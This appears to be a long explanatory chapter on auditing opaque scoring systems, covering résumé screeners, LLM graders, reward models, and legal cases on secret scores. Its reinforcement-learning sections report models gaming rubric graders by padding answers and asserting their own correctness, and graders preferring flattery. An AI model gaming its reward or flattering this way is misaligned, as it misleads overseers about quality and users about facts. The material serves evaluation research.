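One week into the audit, Humantic AI's representatives worked out what the subscription was for and offered to collaborate. The auditors declined because they wanted to avoid conflicts of interest, which meant giving up possible access to the product's data, features and model. They had no reason to believe that the company changed its product in response, but they couldn't rule it out. A company that knew about an audit would have more reason to make its scores look stable than unstable, so any such change probably wouldn't explain the instability they found.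 (Providers that tailor their answers to auditors are a wider problem.)

The audit's sample was also small and young, and Humantic AI returned no profile for 11 of the 32 Twitter accounts, which may have skewed those results. The auditors didn't test the job-fit scores because they didn't know how employers define the ideal candidate or where they set the cut-off. The audit shows that the personality scores were too unstable for decisions about individuals, but it doesn't show how many people lost an interview because of them.

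### Rewritten résumés and language models

More recent audits have tested general-purpose language models as résumé screeners. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect that many employers use such models without adapting them, though business secrecy makes reliable figures hard to find.

The closest recent counterpart to the Crystal test is *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026). Chen and Xiao invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations, using an American database of the skills and tasks that each job requires. Each occupation had two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates. Every candidate got a résumé in bullet points and four rewrites:

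- a wordier version with redundant summaries of the same facts
- a version in paragraphs
- a version with more polished, AI-style prose
- a version with the kind of disorder that appears when software extracts text from a file

A program then rejected any version that lost a required fact or gained a skill relevant to the job, which left 505 of the 510 résumés. The language models scored each résumé separately, and the candidate with the higher score won the comparison. Chen and Xiao measured how often the stronger candidate won, and how often the result changed when both résumés in a pair switched from bullet points to the same new presentation.

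| Screener | Stronger candidate scored higher | Results changed by presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.1% | 28.5% |
| Keyword matching (BM25) | 48.8% | 4.0% |

Keyword matching was by far the most stable of these screeners, but it scored the stronger candidate higher less than half the time. It was stable partly because the test's rewrites were designed to keep many of the key phrases.

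The study counts a result as changed when the two candidates swap places or when they move into or out of a tie. About a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified candidates, for whom a tiny difference in score can decide the result. Even if all of those results had changed, they would account for only about 20 percentage points of Llama-3.1-8B's 29.6% change rate, so at least about 12% of its results for unequally qualified candidates must have changed too.

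Chen and Xiao don't report how often results changed when a model scored identical résumés twice, so some of the instability could be noise. They also used software to check the rewrites and describe no ratings by recruiters, who might have found some versions clearer than others. But the test may understate the problem in one way, because both candidates always received the same new presentation. Any bonus for polish would therefore cancel out, which wouldn't happen among real applicants.

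The study's main weakness is that it tested small, openly available models from 2024 or earlier, which are far less capable than those an employer could use today. It is also uncertain which presentation changes the most results. For another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the disordered layout changed 47.2% of results and the wordier version changed 25.2%. Chen and Xiao treat this breakdown as illustrative because the model was not clearly better than keyword matching at finding the stronger candidate.

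Castleman and colleagues tested larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. They collected 186 real job advertisements and had language models write a résumé that met each job's requirements. They then paired these résumés with versions that lacked some required qualifications or had additional preferred ones, so they knew which candidate in each pair was better. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96% of pairs, and larger, newer models generally did better than smaller, older ones.

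To test how models choose between equally qualified candidates, one audit paired each résumé with a reworded copy that kept the same qualifications, and gave the two versions different signals of race and gender. The models should have chosen neither candidate, but they didn't do so reliably. Because the versions differed in both wording and demographic signals, the result doesn't show which difference influenced the choice. An auditor could separate the two effects by testing reworded copies with the same signals and identical copies with different signals.

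Together, the two studies suggest that better models are good at recognising a more qualified candidate. Neither measured how much wording or format alone affects a current model, or tested a commercial screening product.

### Applicants who never see a score

Unlike the auditors in all these studies, job applicants usually can't read the scores. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California that began in February 2023, applicants allege that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. One plaintiff says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*).

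In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed people to join the age-discrimination claim against Workday as a group. Members must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up this group of more than 15,000 people and to reject the plaintiffs' request to bring wider class actions. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday argues there is no evidence, for the overwhelming majority of members, that its AI scored, sorted, ranked, or screened them. Both requests are due for a hearing on March 9, 2027.

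Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is the defendant's argument, not a finding by the court. If the figures are right, fewer than one in five of these employers used the features, and an applicant could not tell from a rejection whether software had scored the application.

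Sending employers pairs of altered résumés, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did, would only partly solve this problem. It could show that an employer's whole hiring process treats two résumés differently, but not whether the software or a recruiter was responsible. This matters because Workday says that employers make the decisions. A researcher who knew which employers had turned the features on could compare them with the others, though the two groups might differ in other ways.

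A lawsuit can give the plaintiffs evidence that an outside auditor can't get. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that lawyer-client privilege may protect some bias-testing data that Workday prepared at its lawyers' direction, but not the underlying facts about how the tools perform, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). The data may still lack what the plaintiffs need. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages.

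In June 2026 Judge Lin largely refused to dismiss the plaintiffs' revised complaint. In one surviving claim, the plaintiffs allege that the tools treat employment gaps linked to medical leave as a proxy for disability. To test for this indirect effect, an auditor would have to add or remove the gap itself.

In January 2026, two job applicants filed *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a lawsuit that doesn't depend on proving bias and could give applicants a right to see their scores. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold's hiring platform secretly gathers personal data and rates each applicant's likelihood of success from 0 to 5. They argue that these ratings are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law that also covers credit reports. If so, Eightfold would have to follow the law's rules on disclosure, consent and the correction of errors. According to the complaint, applicants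 have "no meaningful opportunity to review or dispute" the report before it affects a hiring decision.

Eightfold replies that it is not a consumer reporting agency and that it makes software employers use internally to analyse information that applicants provide, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The law firm Fox Rothschild, in *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026), thinks the plaintiffs' argument grows stronger as a tool moves from organising facts, such as job titles, to judging a candidate's qualities. A federal consumer agency said in 2024 guidance that the law covers such algorithmic scores, but it withdrew the guidance in 2025. The court heard Eightfold's motion to dismiss on August 4, 2026, and had not ruled by September, when Epstein Becker Green reviewed the case. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the question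 as open on October 1.

A win for the plaintiffs would not by itself make an audit possible. An applicant who received a score and a chance to correct errors would have only one score, with no right to submit an altered résumé and compare the results. The comparison could also mislead if, as the plaintiffs allege, Eightfold uses social-media profiles, location and device activity, because an invented applicant would have none of that data and a real applicant's data could change between queries. An auditor could check for outside data with a near-blank résumé like those in the Humantic AI audit, submitting a page that contains only a real person's email address and seeing whether a detailed profile comes back. For now, only someone with an employer's access to the platform could see the result.

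## Tests of language models used as graders

To grade with a language model, a developer sends it one text containing an instruction, a rubric (scoring guide), the question and the answer. The model replies in text, and a program extracts the score. For example, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, gave two models a student's answer and a description of what each score from 1 to 10 means. They told the models to ignore grammar, spelling and style, and asked for a whole number with a short justification.

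Other graders use a checklist. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) uses a model to decide whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes something bad. The score is the combined weight of the good criteria met and the bad ones avoided, divided by the weight of all the criteria, with minus signs ignored throughout. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 for naming the right drug, 3 for the dose and −2 for recommending a dangerous combination. An answer that names the drug, omits the dose and avoids the combination scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

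Language models are popular as graders because they save time and money. RAND, an American research institute, found that its best model grader did about as well as a small pilot group of human non-experts and took several orders of magnitude less time and money. Language models now score student work, AI benchmarks and the outputs that developers use to train other models. An error can lower a student's mark, put the wrong model at the top of a ranking or train a new model to behave badly.

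Telling a grader to ignore style doesn't always work. Jadhav and colleagues rewrote 20 essays in informal language, which lowered their average score by 1.90 points when Llama 3.3 was the grader and by 1.20 when it was Qwen 2.5. Phrasing typical of non-native speakers lowered scores by 1.35 and 0.90 points respectively, and grammatical errors by 0.60 and 0.30. In maths and programming, most of the score changes were too small to distinguish from chance. But human graders did not score the altered essays separately, so slang may have weakened some of the arguments. The models are also older, and misspellings barely changed the scores from Walsh and Ivan's grader, which combines a language model with a regression.

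*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) found that paraphrasing student answers had almost no effect on a grader's accuracy, while replacing words with synonyms reduced accuracy the most. Some of the synonyms changed the meaning, so the grader was sometimes right to mark the answer wrong.

### The Judge Reliability Harness

Dev and colleagues at RAND built the Judge Reliability Harness, software that runs a standard set of tests on any language-model grader. RAND released it in February 2026, and a paper followed in March. The harness uses a language model to alter answers from a benchmark. A person can then accept, correct or reject each altered answer before the grader scores it.

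The edits change the layout, paraphrase the text, make it longer or shorter, or reverse its content. The harness also submits identical copies and generates new essays meant to deserve each grade. To test graders of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, it edits the record of an agent's actions to add or remove a violation of the rubric.

Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, all of which newer models have since overtaken. They used four benchmarks:

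- PERSUADE, a collection of argumentative essays by students in grades 6 to 12, scored from 1 to 6
- FORTRESS, which tests whether AI models resist misuse that threatens national security or public safety
- HarmBench, which tests whether models produce harmful content
- AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks

On FORTRESS and HarmBench, the graders mostly gave yes-or-no verdicts. The table shows how often the score matched the expected one, averaged over the four graders.

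| Test | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout changes (three tests) | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% | Not reported | 72.5% |
| Reversed content | Not tested | 63.3% | 50.0% |
| Essays written for each grade | 68.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

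No grader was reliable in every test. Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest, had the best average on HarmBench (74%) and FORTRESS (79%), but matched only 53% of the expected scores on PERSUADE. On AgentHarm, Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4.5, whose written reasoning often contradicted its scores. Opus missed 5 of 16 violations. Gemini missed only 2, but flagged 4 of 16 records that should have passed.

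After reversals on FORTRESS, the graders gave the expected verdict half the time, no better than chance. Either the graders were overstable or some of the reversals had failed, although the researchers reviewed the altered answers and found none that needed correcting. Automatic editing was much less successful on the agent records. People had to correct 14 of the 16 records with added violations, mainly because safety restrictions limited what the editing model would write.

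Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout hurt the graders' performance more than paraphrasing did. The averages for PERSUADE and HarmBench support this, but on FORTRESS paraphrasing hurt performance more. The comparison also needs the graders' results on the unaltered texts as a baseline, because the harness compares each score with the expected score, not with the grader's score for the original. A grader that gives every version of an essay a 4 when the expected score is 3 would fail every consistency test, even though its scores never changed.

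The identical copies provide this baseline. On PERSUADE, graders gave them the expected score 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 42.5% across the three layout tests, so layout changes had no visible harmful effect there. Layout changes didn't increase the average error either, which was 0.83 points both for identical copies and after layout changes, compared with 0.95 after paraphrasing. HarmBench was the only dataset on which graders gave the expected score clearly less often after layout changes (56% on average) than for both identical copies and paraphrases. The paper also suggests that typos are more likely to disrupt graders than changes in meaning are, but it didn't test typos.

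Most of these tests used only ten items, so one item changes a grader's result by ten percentage points. If a grader matches six of ten expected scores, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 26% to 88%. Because all four graders scored the same ten items, averaging their results reduces this uncertainty less than it would if each had scored different items. The paper also gives ten items for HarmBench, but percentages such as 53.3% fit 15 items. Dev and colleagues call the results preliminary.

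They also found that essay grading was more fragile than yes-or-no judgement, but most of the apparent difference may come from the scoring scale. Across all tests, the graders matched 48% of expected scores on PERSUADE, 65% on HarmBench and 70% on FORTRESS. Random guessing would match about 17% of essay scores, which use a six-point scale, and 50% of yes-or-no verdicts. Correcting for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does, gives about 0.37 for PERSUADE, 0.30 for HarmBench and 0.41 for FORTRESS.

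Exact agreement also treats an error of one point the same as an error of five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the expected score on at least five of the ten paraphrased essays, but its average error across all ten was 1.2 points, so it missed the others by an average of at least 2.4 points. A future test should report the change from the grader's own original score, in points, and use far more essays.

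### Rewording the instructions

Audits usually change the item being graded and keep the grader's instructions fixed, but *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (October 2026) changed the instructions and kept the items fixed. A language model wrote four rewordings of each existing grading instruction. For instance, one version used the word "understandable" where another used "clear and easy to comprehend". Five models were each given all five versions, which made 825 conditions across 33 combinations of task and dataset.

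The study mainly measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, and treated the five wordings as the raters. When the models received identical instructions five times, kappa was 0.89. With reworded instructions, it fell to 0.24 according to the paper's text, or 0.40 according to the average in its main table. Ten people who scored 650 items with the same rewordings had a kappa of 0.80. By either figure, rewording affected the models much more than the people.

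The effect depended on the task. Average kappa was 0.69 for judging whether an answer followed from the evidence, 0.47 for judging whether it was correct, and 0.26 for judging the overall quality of a conversation. The baseline of 0.89 also required a temperature close to zero. At a temperature of 0.7, repeating identical instructions gave a kappa of only 0.39, so a user at that setting may get about as much disagreement without changing the instructions.

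Rewording sometimes changed which AI model ranked first. The study ranked four models by their answers to factual questions, and their positions changed in 43% of comparisons between wordings. GPT-4o ranged from first to third and a Qwen model from first to fourth. On one set of conversations, the ranking never changed. Each ranking used 100 answers per task, averaged over three samples, so models of similar quality could easily swap places.

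It is less clear how well the findings apply to newer graders. The study compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 and found they agreed well on factual tasks (a kappa of 0.82) but poorly on summaries (0.25). This comparison doesn't show how much GPT-5.1's own scores change when someone rewords its instructions.

An outsider usually can't test how rewording the instructions affects a commercial grader, because the vendor writes them and rarely shows them. The outsider can vary only the essay or résumé, so the audit's results apply to one unknown wording of the instructions. If the vendor rewords them, scores may change even though the underlying model hasn't. Resubmitting the same inputs can reveal that scores have changed, but not why. Benchmarks that publish their grading instructions are easier to audit, because anyone can reword them and run the grader again.

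### Reward models

Reward models, which score a model's outputs during its training, often return a number directly, without a rubric. Developers typically train them on pairs of responses from which a person has chosen the better one. The usual formula turns two scores, *r*₁ and *r*₂, into the probability that a person would prefer the first response:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points means 88%.

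In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading reward models, including some that compared two responses directly. They applied 28 kinds of edit to pairs of responses, usually altering both in the same way so that the better response should still win. In maths problems, swapping the formats of the two responses' final answers could reduce accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The reward model whose scores were most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead after 18 of the 28 edits.

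Wu and colleagues also trained their own reward model by the standard method. With altered inputs, its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on ordinary conversations and from 86.6% to 65.9% on coding and maths, where guessing would give 50%. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the category. Some of the other edits were adversarial, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program, so the average drops are larger than ordinary variation in wording would cause.

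In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested which features reward models favour. They used the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues to make pairs of responses that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, with 100 questions for each feature. Four reward models preferred the longer response 60.1% of the time and the one with a list 89.5% of the time. Overall, the models disagreed with the majority of human raters on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness.

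The human raters mostly shared the preference for lists, so it is a less serious fault than it looks. The reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. People did not share the preference for flattery, however. Three general-purpose language models used as graders preferred the flattering response about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The training data may be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one response contained it. The imbalance is slight, but on the test pairs the reward models favoured jargon far more than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that training can turn a weak pattern in human choices into a strong rule.

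### Training a model against a flawed score

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the grader's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, much like the earlier equation *S* = *aC* + *bF* + *E*. Over thousands of answers, the noise largely averages out, but the bias doesn't. If a grader gives 0.1 points per extra paragraph, training will favour more paragraphs for as long as adding them is an easy way to gain points.

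Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and science questions. They used GPT-4o-mini as the grader in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. Every 25 training steps, they had three stronger models check the rubric criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini, the share that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. About a third of the wrongly credited criteria required two things when the answer supplied only one.

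The problem remained with the better grader because the rubrics were incomplete. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, so longer answers had more chances to score. The study used one training run per setting and relied on language models for the final judgement, but the three checkers agreed on the direction of each change.

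A model can also learn to assert that its answer is good. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a trained model's average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42 when a language model regraded its answers under new instructions. The new instructions gave no credit for claims of correctness and required a supporting quotation for each content criterion. Some of the fall may have occurred because they were stricter in general.

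### Averaging over rewordings

If a score depends on the wording of the instructions, a developer can use several wordings and combine the results. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* compared ways of doing this on three collections with human scores. The table shows the correlation between the grader's scores and the human ones.

| Method | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording only | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
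| Average of five wordings | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Score given by more than half of the wordings, other items dropped | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| The same, with averages for the other items | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The study recommends the third method, but part of its advantage comes from dropping the harder items. On tasks with more than two possible scores, about 41% of items received no majority score across the wordings. The method drops these items, but a school has to grade all its essays. When they are included, simple averaging does better on two of the three collections.

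Averaging grades across wordings improved the correlation by 0.05 to 0.12, but the study didn't compare this with using one wording five times at a higher temperature, so the gain may come from repetition. An average can also take values between whole grades, which may raise the correlation. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the wordings share.

Using five wordings takes five times as many calls as using one. In the study, a small model trained to predict which items needed all five reduced the average to about two calls per item.

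### Retraining the grader

Wu and colleagues trained their reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase, by adding a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the two scores. On ordinary conversations, this reduced the drop in accuracy caused by altering the pairs from 15.3 to 7.9 percentage points. Some of that reduction came from a 3.1-point fall in accuracy on the original pairs. On altered pairs, accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points in three of four categories and fell by 2 in the fourth, safety. The penalty also helped with edits that the training hadn't included. When the researchers used the retrained reward model to choose responses, another language model preferred its choices to those of the standard reward model in up to 59% of cases.

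Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs in which the worse response had more of the unwanted feature. The reward models' disagreement with human raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5% overall, mostly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original models had not favoured either feature more than people did, so the extra training overcorrected.

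A developer can also make the score harder to exploit during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the model can less easily benefit from one badly judged criterion. This raised the trained model's score from a stronger grader by up to 3% on a medical benchmark and 7% on a research one.

### Adjusting for length

The simplest correction for length subtracts a fixed amount per word from the score. It works only if the grader rewards length and length itself is the problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured wordy versions of correct maths answers, while newer ones could penalise them. Subtracting points for length would add to that penalty.

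*Patterning in Practice* (2026) tested a length-only correction on pairs of responses, one better than the other. Accuracy rose from 42.0% to 72.0% on the hard pairs, where the better response has the plainer style, but fell from 87.6% to 46.3% on the easy pairs, where it has the more elaborate style. The correction had mostly replaced a preference for long answers with a preference for short ones. This was a single run with a strong correction, and a weaker correction might have done less harm.

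Shortening the answers may not fix the underlying fault. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model trained against a rubric gave less appropriate answers than before. A variant gave answers that were 42% shorter but no more appropriate.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show that a length penalty can make a model more confident and less accurate. They trained a small Llama model against a reward model, with no penalty or with a deduction of 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. Raising the penalty from zero to 8 points shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but it also raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on open-ended factual questions from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty caused neither change. One likely reason is that expressing doubt takes extra words, so a length penalty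 discourages it.

A test of the corrected grader on a fixed set of answers could miss this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can always distinguish a correction that works from one that overcorrects or moves the bias to another feature, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The result of training also depends on the model being trained, which may produce answers unlike any in the test set. The researchers recommend briefly training a model against the corrected grader, or using the grader to pick the best of many answers, and then checking the resulting answers for accuracy, length, confidence and flattery. An auditor can alter essays to show that a grader rewards length, but has to examine the trained model's own answers to find out what the model learned from that grader.

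## Trade secrets and the law on outside testing

Companies that sell scoring systems usually keep their formulas secret, and the law often lets them. A 2016 EU directive, quoted by the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), sets three conditions for a trade secret. People in the field must not generally know the information or be able to get it easily, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A credit scorer's table of weights would normally qualify if the company restricts access to it and shows customers only the scores.

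American definitions are similar. Texas public-records law, as the Texas Attorney General quotes it, requires that other people can't readily find out a trade secret "through proper means". A very simple formula might fail this condition. In the earlier example, three loan applications were enough to recover the linear credit score, so its owner would struggle to argue that nobody could readily work it out. The inner workings of a large language model are much more likely to meet the condition.

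A vendor that claims secrecy may withhold far more than the formula. Altering inputs can recover some of what is missing:

| What the vendor withholds | What an auditor can learn from altered inputs |
|---|---|
| Features | Which parts of the input change the score, and sometimes whether the system adds data from elsewhere |
| Weights | Exact values for a simple, unrounded linear score, but otherwise only the typical effect of each edit |
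| Reference group | Whether percentiles have moved while scores stayed the same, but not who is in the group |
| Update dates | Roughly when scores changed, if the auditor resubmits the same inputs regularly |
| Validation data | Almost nothing |

Validation data are the records a vendor uses to compare its scores with another measure, such as human grades or later job performance. Without them, an auditor can show that a hiring score doesn't change with file format but can't show that it predicts who will do the job well.

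Courts tend to protect a scoring system's algorithm, training data, performance statistics and method descriptions together as trade secrets. *The Weaponization of Trade Secret Law* (Chan, 2024) argues that courts should protect only the algorithm. This would give an auditor much of the information that queries can't provide, while letting the vendor keep its weights secret. A vendor could reply that good training data are often the most expensive part of its product.

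### Testing a product and taking a secret

Trade-secret law mostly concerns how someone obtains information. Copying a file of weights from a vendor's server or bribing an employee to hand it over is unlawful. Buying a product and studying it to work out how it operates, known as reverse engineering, is usually lawful. The US federal trade-secret statute excludes reverse engineering from its definition of "improper means". The EU directive allows people to observe, study and test a product that they lawfully possess or that is available to the public.

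The distinction reflects the purpose of the law. A patent holder publishes an invention and in return can, for a time, stop everyone else from using it, whereas the owner of a trade secret publishes nothing and is protected only against people who acquire or use the secret unfairly. Chan traces this limit to early American cases. In 1868 a Massachusetts court stopped an employee of a cloth manufacturer from passing its secret methods to a competitor. But in 1908 a Michigan court refused to give a manufacturer exclusive use of a process that was common in other industries, because doing so would encourage monopoly.

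An audit with altered inputs carries less trade-secret risk because the auditor sends résumés or essays and receives the scores that any customer would receive. Learning that a PDF scores 0.9 points lower than plain text doesn't require access to anything the vendor has hidden.

A contract can narrow this freedom to test. The EU directive protects testing only if the tester has no valid legal duty not to acquire the secret, and a subscription agreement may create such a duty by banning reverse engineering. Terms of service may also prohibit false information, automated submissions or the publication of test results. An auditor who breaks these terms risks losing the account and being sued for breach of contract, even if every query was otherwise lawful.

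The number of queries may also matter. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court considered a competitor that had used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. The court held that this could be an improper way to acquire the database behind the quotes, even though anyone could look up a single quote. An audit of 300 pairs of essays collects far less data, but an attempt to copy an entire scoring model would more closely resemble the conduct in that case. Auditors should therefore collect only the scores they need to answer their question, and keep a dated copy of the terms they accepted.

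### The refused phone contract

The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet concluded that she was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it replied that a trade secret relieved it of any duty to say more. In 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that this explanation was not enough.

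The information also appeared to be wrong, because it showed CK to have very good credit, whereas the actual assessment had led to the refusal. The Vienna court responsible for enforcing the 2019 ruling asked an expert what CK would need to understand her score. The expert listed her personal data, the formula, the value it assigned to each item, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

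The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how much the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitled CK to know. On February 27, 2025, the Court ruled that a person in CK's position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough. A company also cannot refuse to explain a calculation because it is complicated.

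The Court also said that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is the kind of information that an audit with altered inputs produces. For example, if CK scored 480 and the phone company required 500, Dun & Bradstreet might tell her that living at her address for three years instead of one would have raised her score to 505. An auditor could learn the same thing by changing only the length of residence and comparing the two scores.

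This supports the method as a way to explain a score, but it doesn't give anyone a right to use it. The Court left the decision in CK's case to the Vienna court and did not require companies to accept altered applications from outsiders. The company would choose which changes to report, so it could mention length of residence and leave out the neighbourhood. CK's experience shows why someone should check what the company reports. If an auditor submits an application with three years of residence and it scores 485, the company's explanation is wrong or incomplete.

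Explanations of this kind can also reveal a trade secret. If a score is linear, telling a customer the exact effect of changing each item of data reveals all the weights. The Court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR, because it decided the outcome in advance.

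According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue. In a March 11 letter, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), told the financial services trade body that it would apply the ruling immediately. It expects an explanation to address the customer's own case, and thinks a general description of the method will probably not be enough. It also warned that companies that fail to provide the required information can be fined.

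The right to an explanation belongs to the person who received the decision. The ruling concerned decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects, so a lender could argue that the rule doesn't apply where an employee genuinely reviews each score. An outside auditor has no right to an explanation, but could ask volunteers to request theirs and then compare the answers. If two people with similar data received incompatible explanations, their cases would be a good place to begin testing.

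### Secret scores in American courts

Americans have challenged secret scores under the constitutional right to due process, which requires the government to follow a fair procedure before taking away someone's liberty or property. The best-known case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Loomis* (2016), which concerned the risk-assessment tool COMPAS.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing from a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report for the sentencing judge included three COMPAS scores, each on a scale of 1 to 10, for the risks of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. All three put Loomis at high risk. The judge refused probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

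Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, would not reveal how it weighted the factors. Loomis argued that this made it impossible to check the scores. An expert witness testified that the judge didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Northpointe's developer had said that the tool was not designed for sentencing, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

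All seven justices nevertheless upheld the sentence. They reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, such as the 12 previous arrests it listed, and could argue that other evidence showed the scores to be wrong. The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without them. The justices did restrict how judges may use COMPAS, ruling that a score can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender could safely live in the community. They also required reports containing the scores to warn judges about four things:

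- the developer had kept the weights secret
- nobody had completed a study of the tool's accuracy in Wisconsin
- some studies had questioned whether it rated too many minority offenders as high-risk
- such tools need regular monitoring and updating as populations change

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

Checking the answers reveals much less than checking the score. Loomis could confirm that the report had the right number of arrests, but not whether 12 arrests added one point to the score or five. Black-box access would have helped with this and with another of his complaints, that COMPAS took sex into account. Entering the same answers once for a man and once for a woman would have shown whether sex changed the scores of someone with this record, unless rounding to whole points hid the effect.

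Querying COMPAS could not have shown whether a high score meant a high risk of reoffending in Wisconsin. That requires records of who reoffended. Studies elsewhere had reached different conclusions about the tool's accuracy. A New York study found it satisfactory. A 2007 report for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there, while a 2010 study found that the general scale met the usual standard of accuracy but the violence scale did not.

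Teachers in Houston had more success. Their school district used software from SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved students' test scores compared with the state average. The software divided this estimate by its standard error and sorted the results into five ratings, with the lowest for anything below −2. A teacher at −2.01 therefore got a worse rating than one at −1.99, although the difference is meaningless. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

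SAS kept its equations and code secret from both the district and the teachers. The district didn't check the scores, and admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own. The teachers' expert also failed to reproduce them, despite having much more access to the code than a teacher would. To fix even a known error, the district would have had to pay SAS to rerun the whole analysis, and correcting one teacher's data could have changed everyone else's scores.

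In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed the teachers' due process claim to go ahead. The judge compared the teachers, who had no way to test the evidence against them, with two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeals court had overturned those dismissals because the urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers couldn't have them retested.

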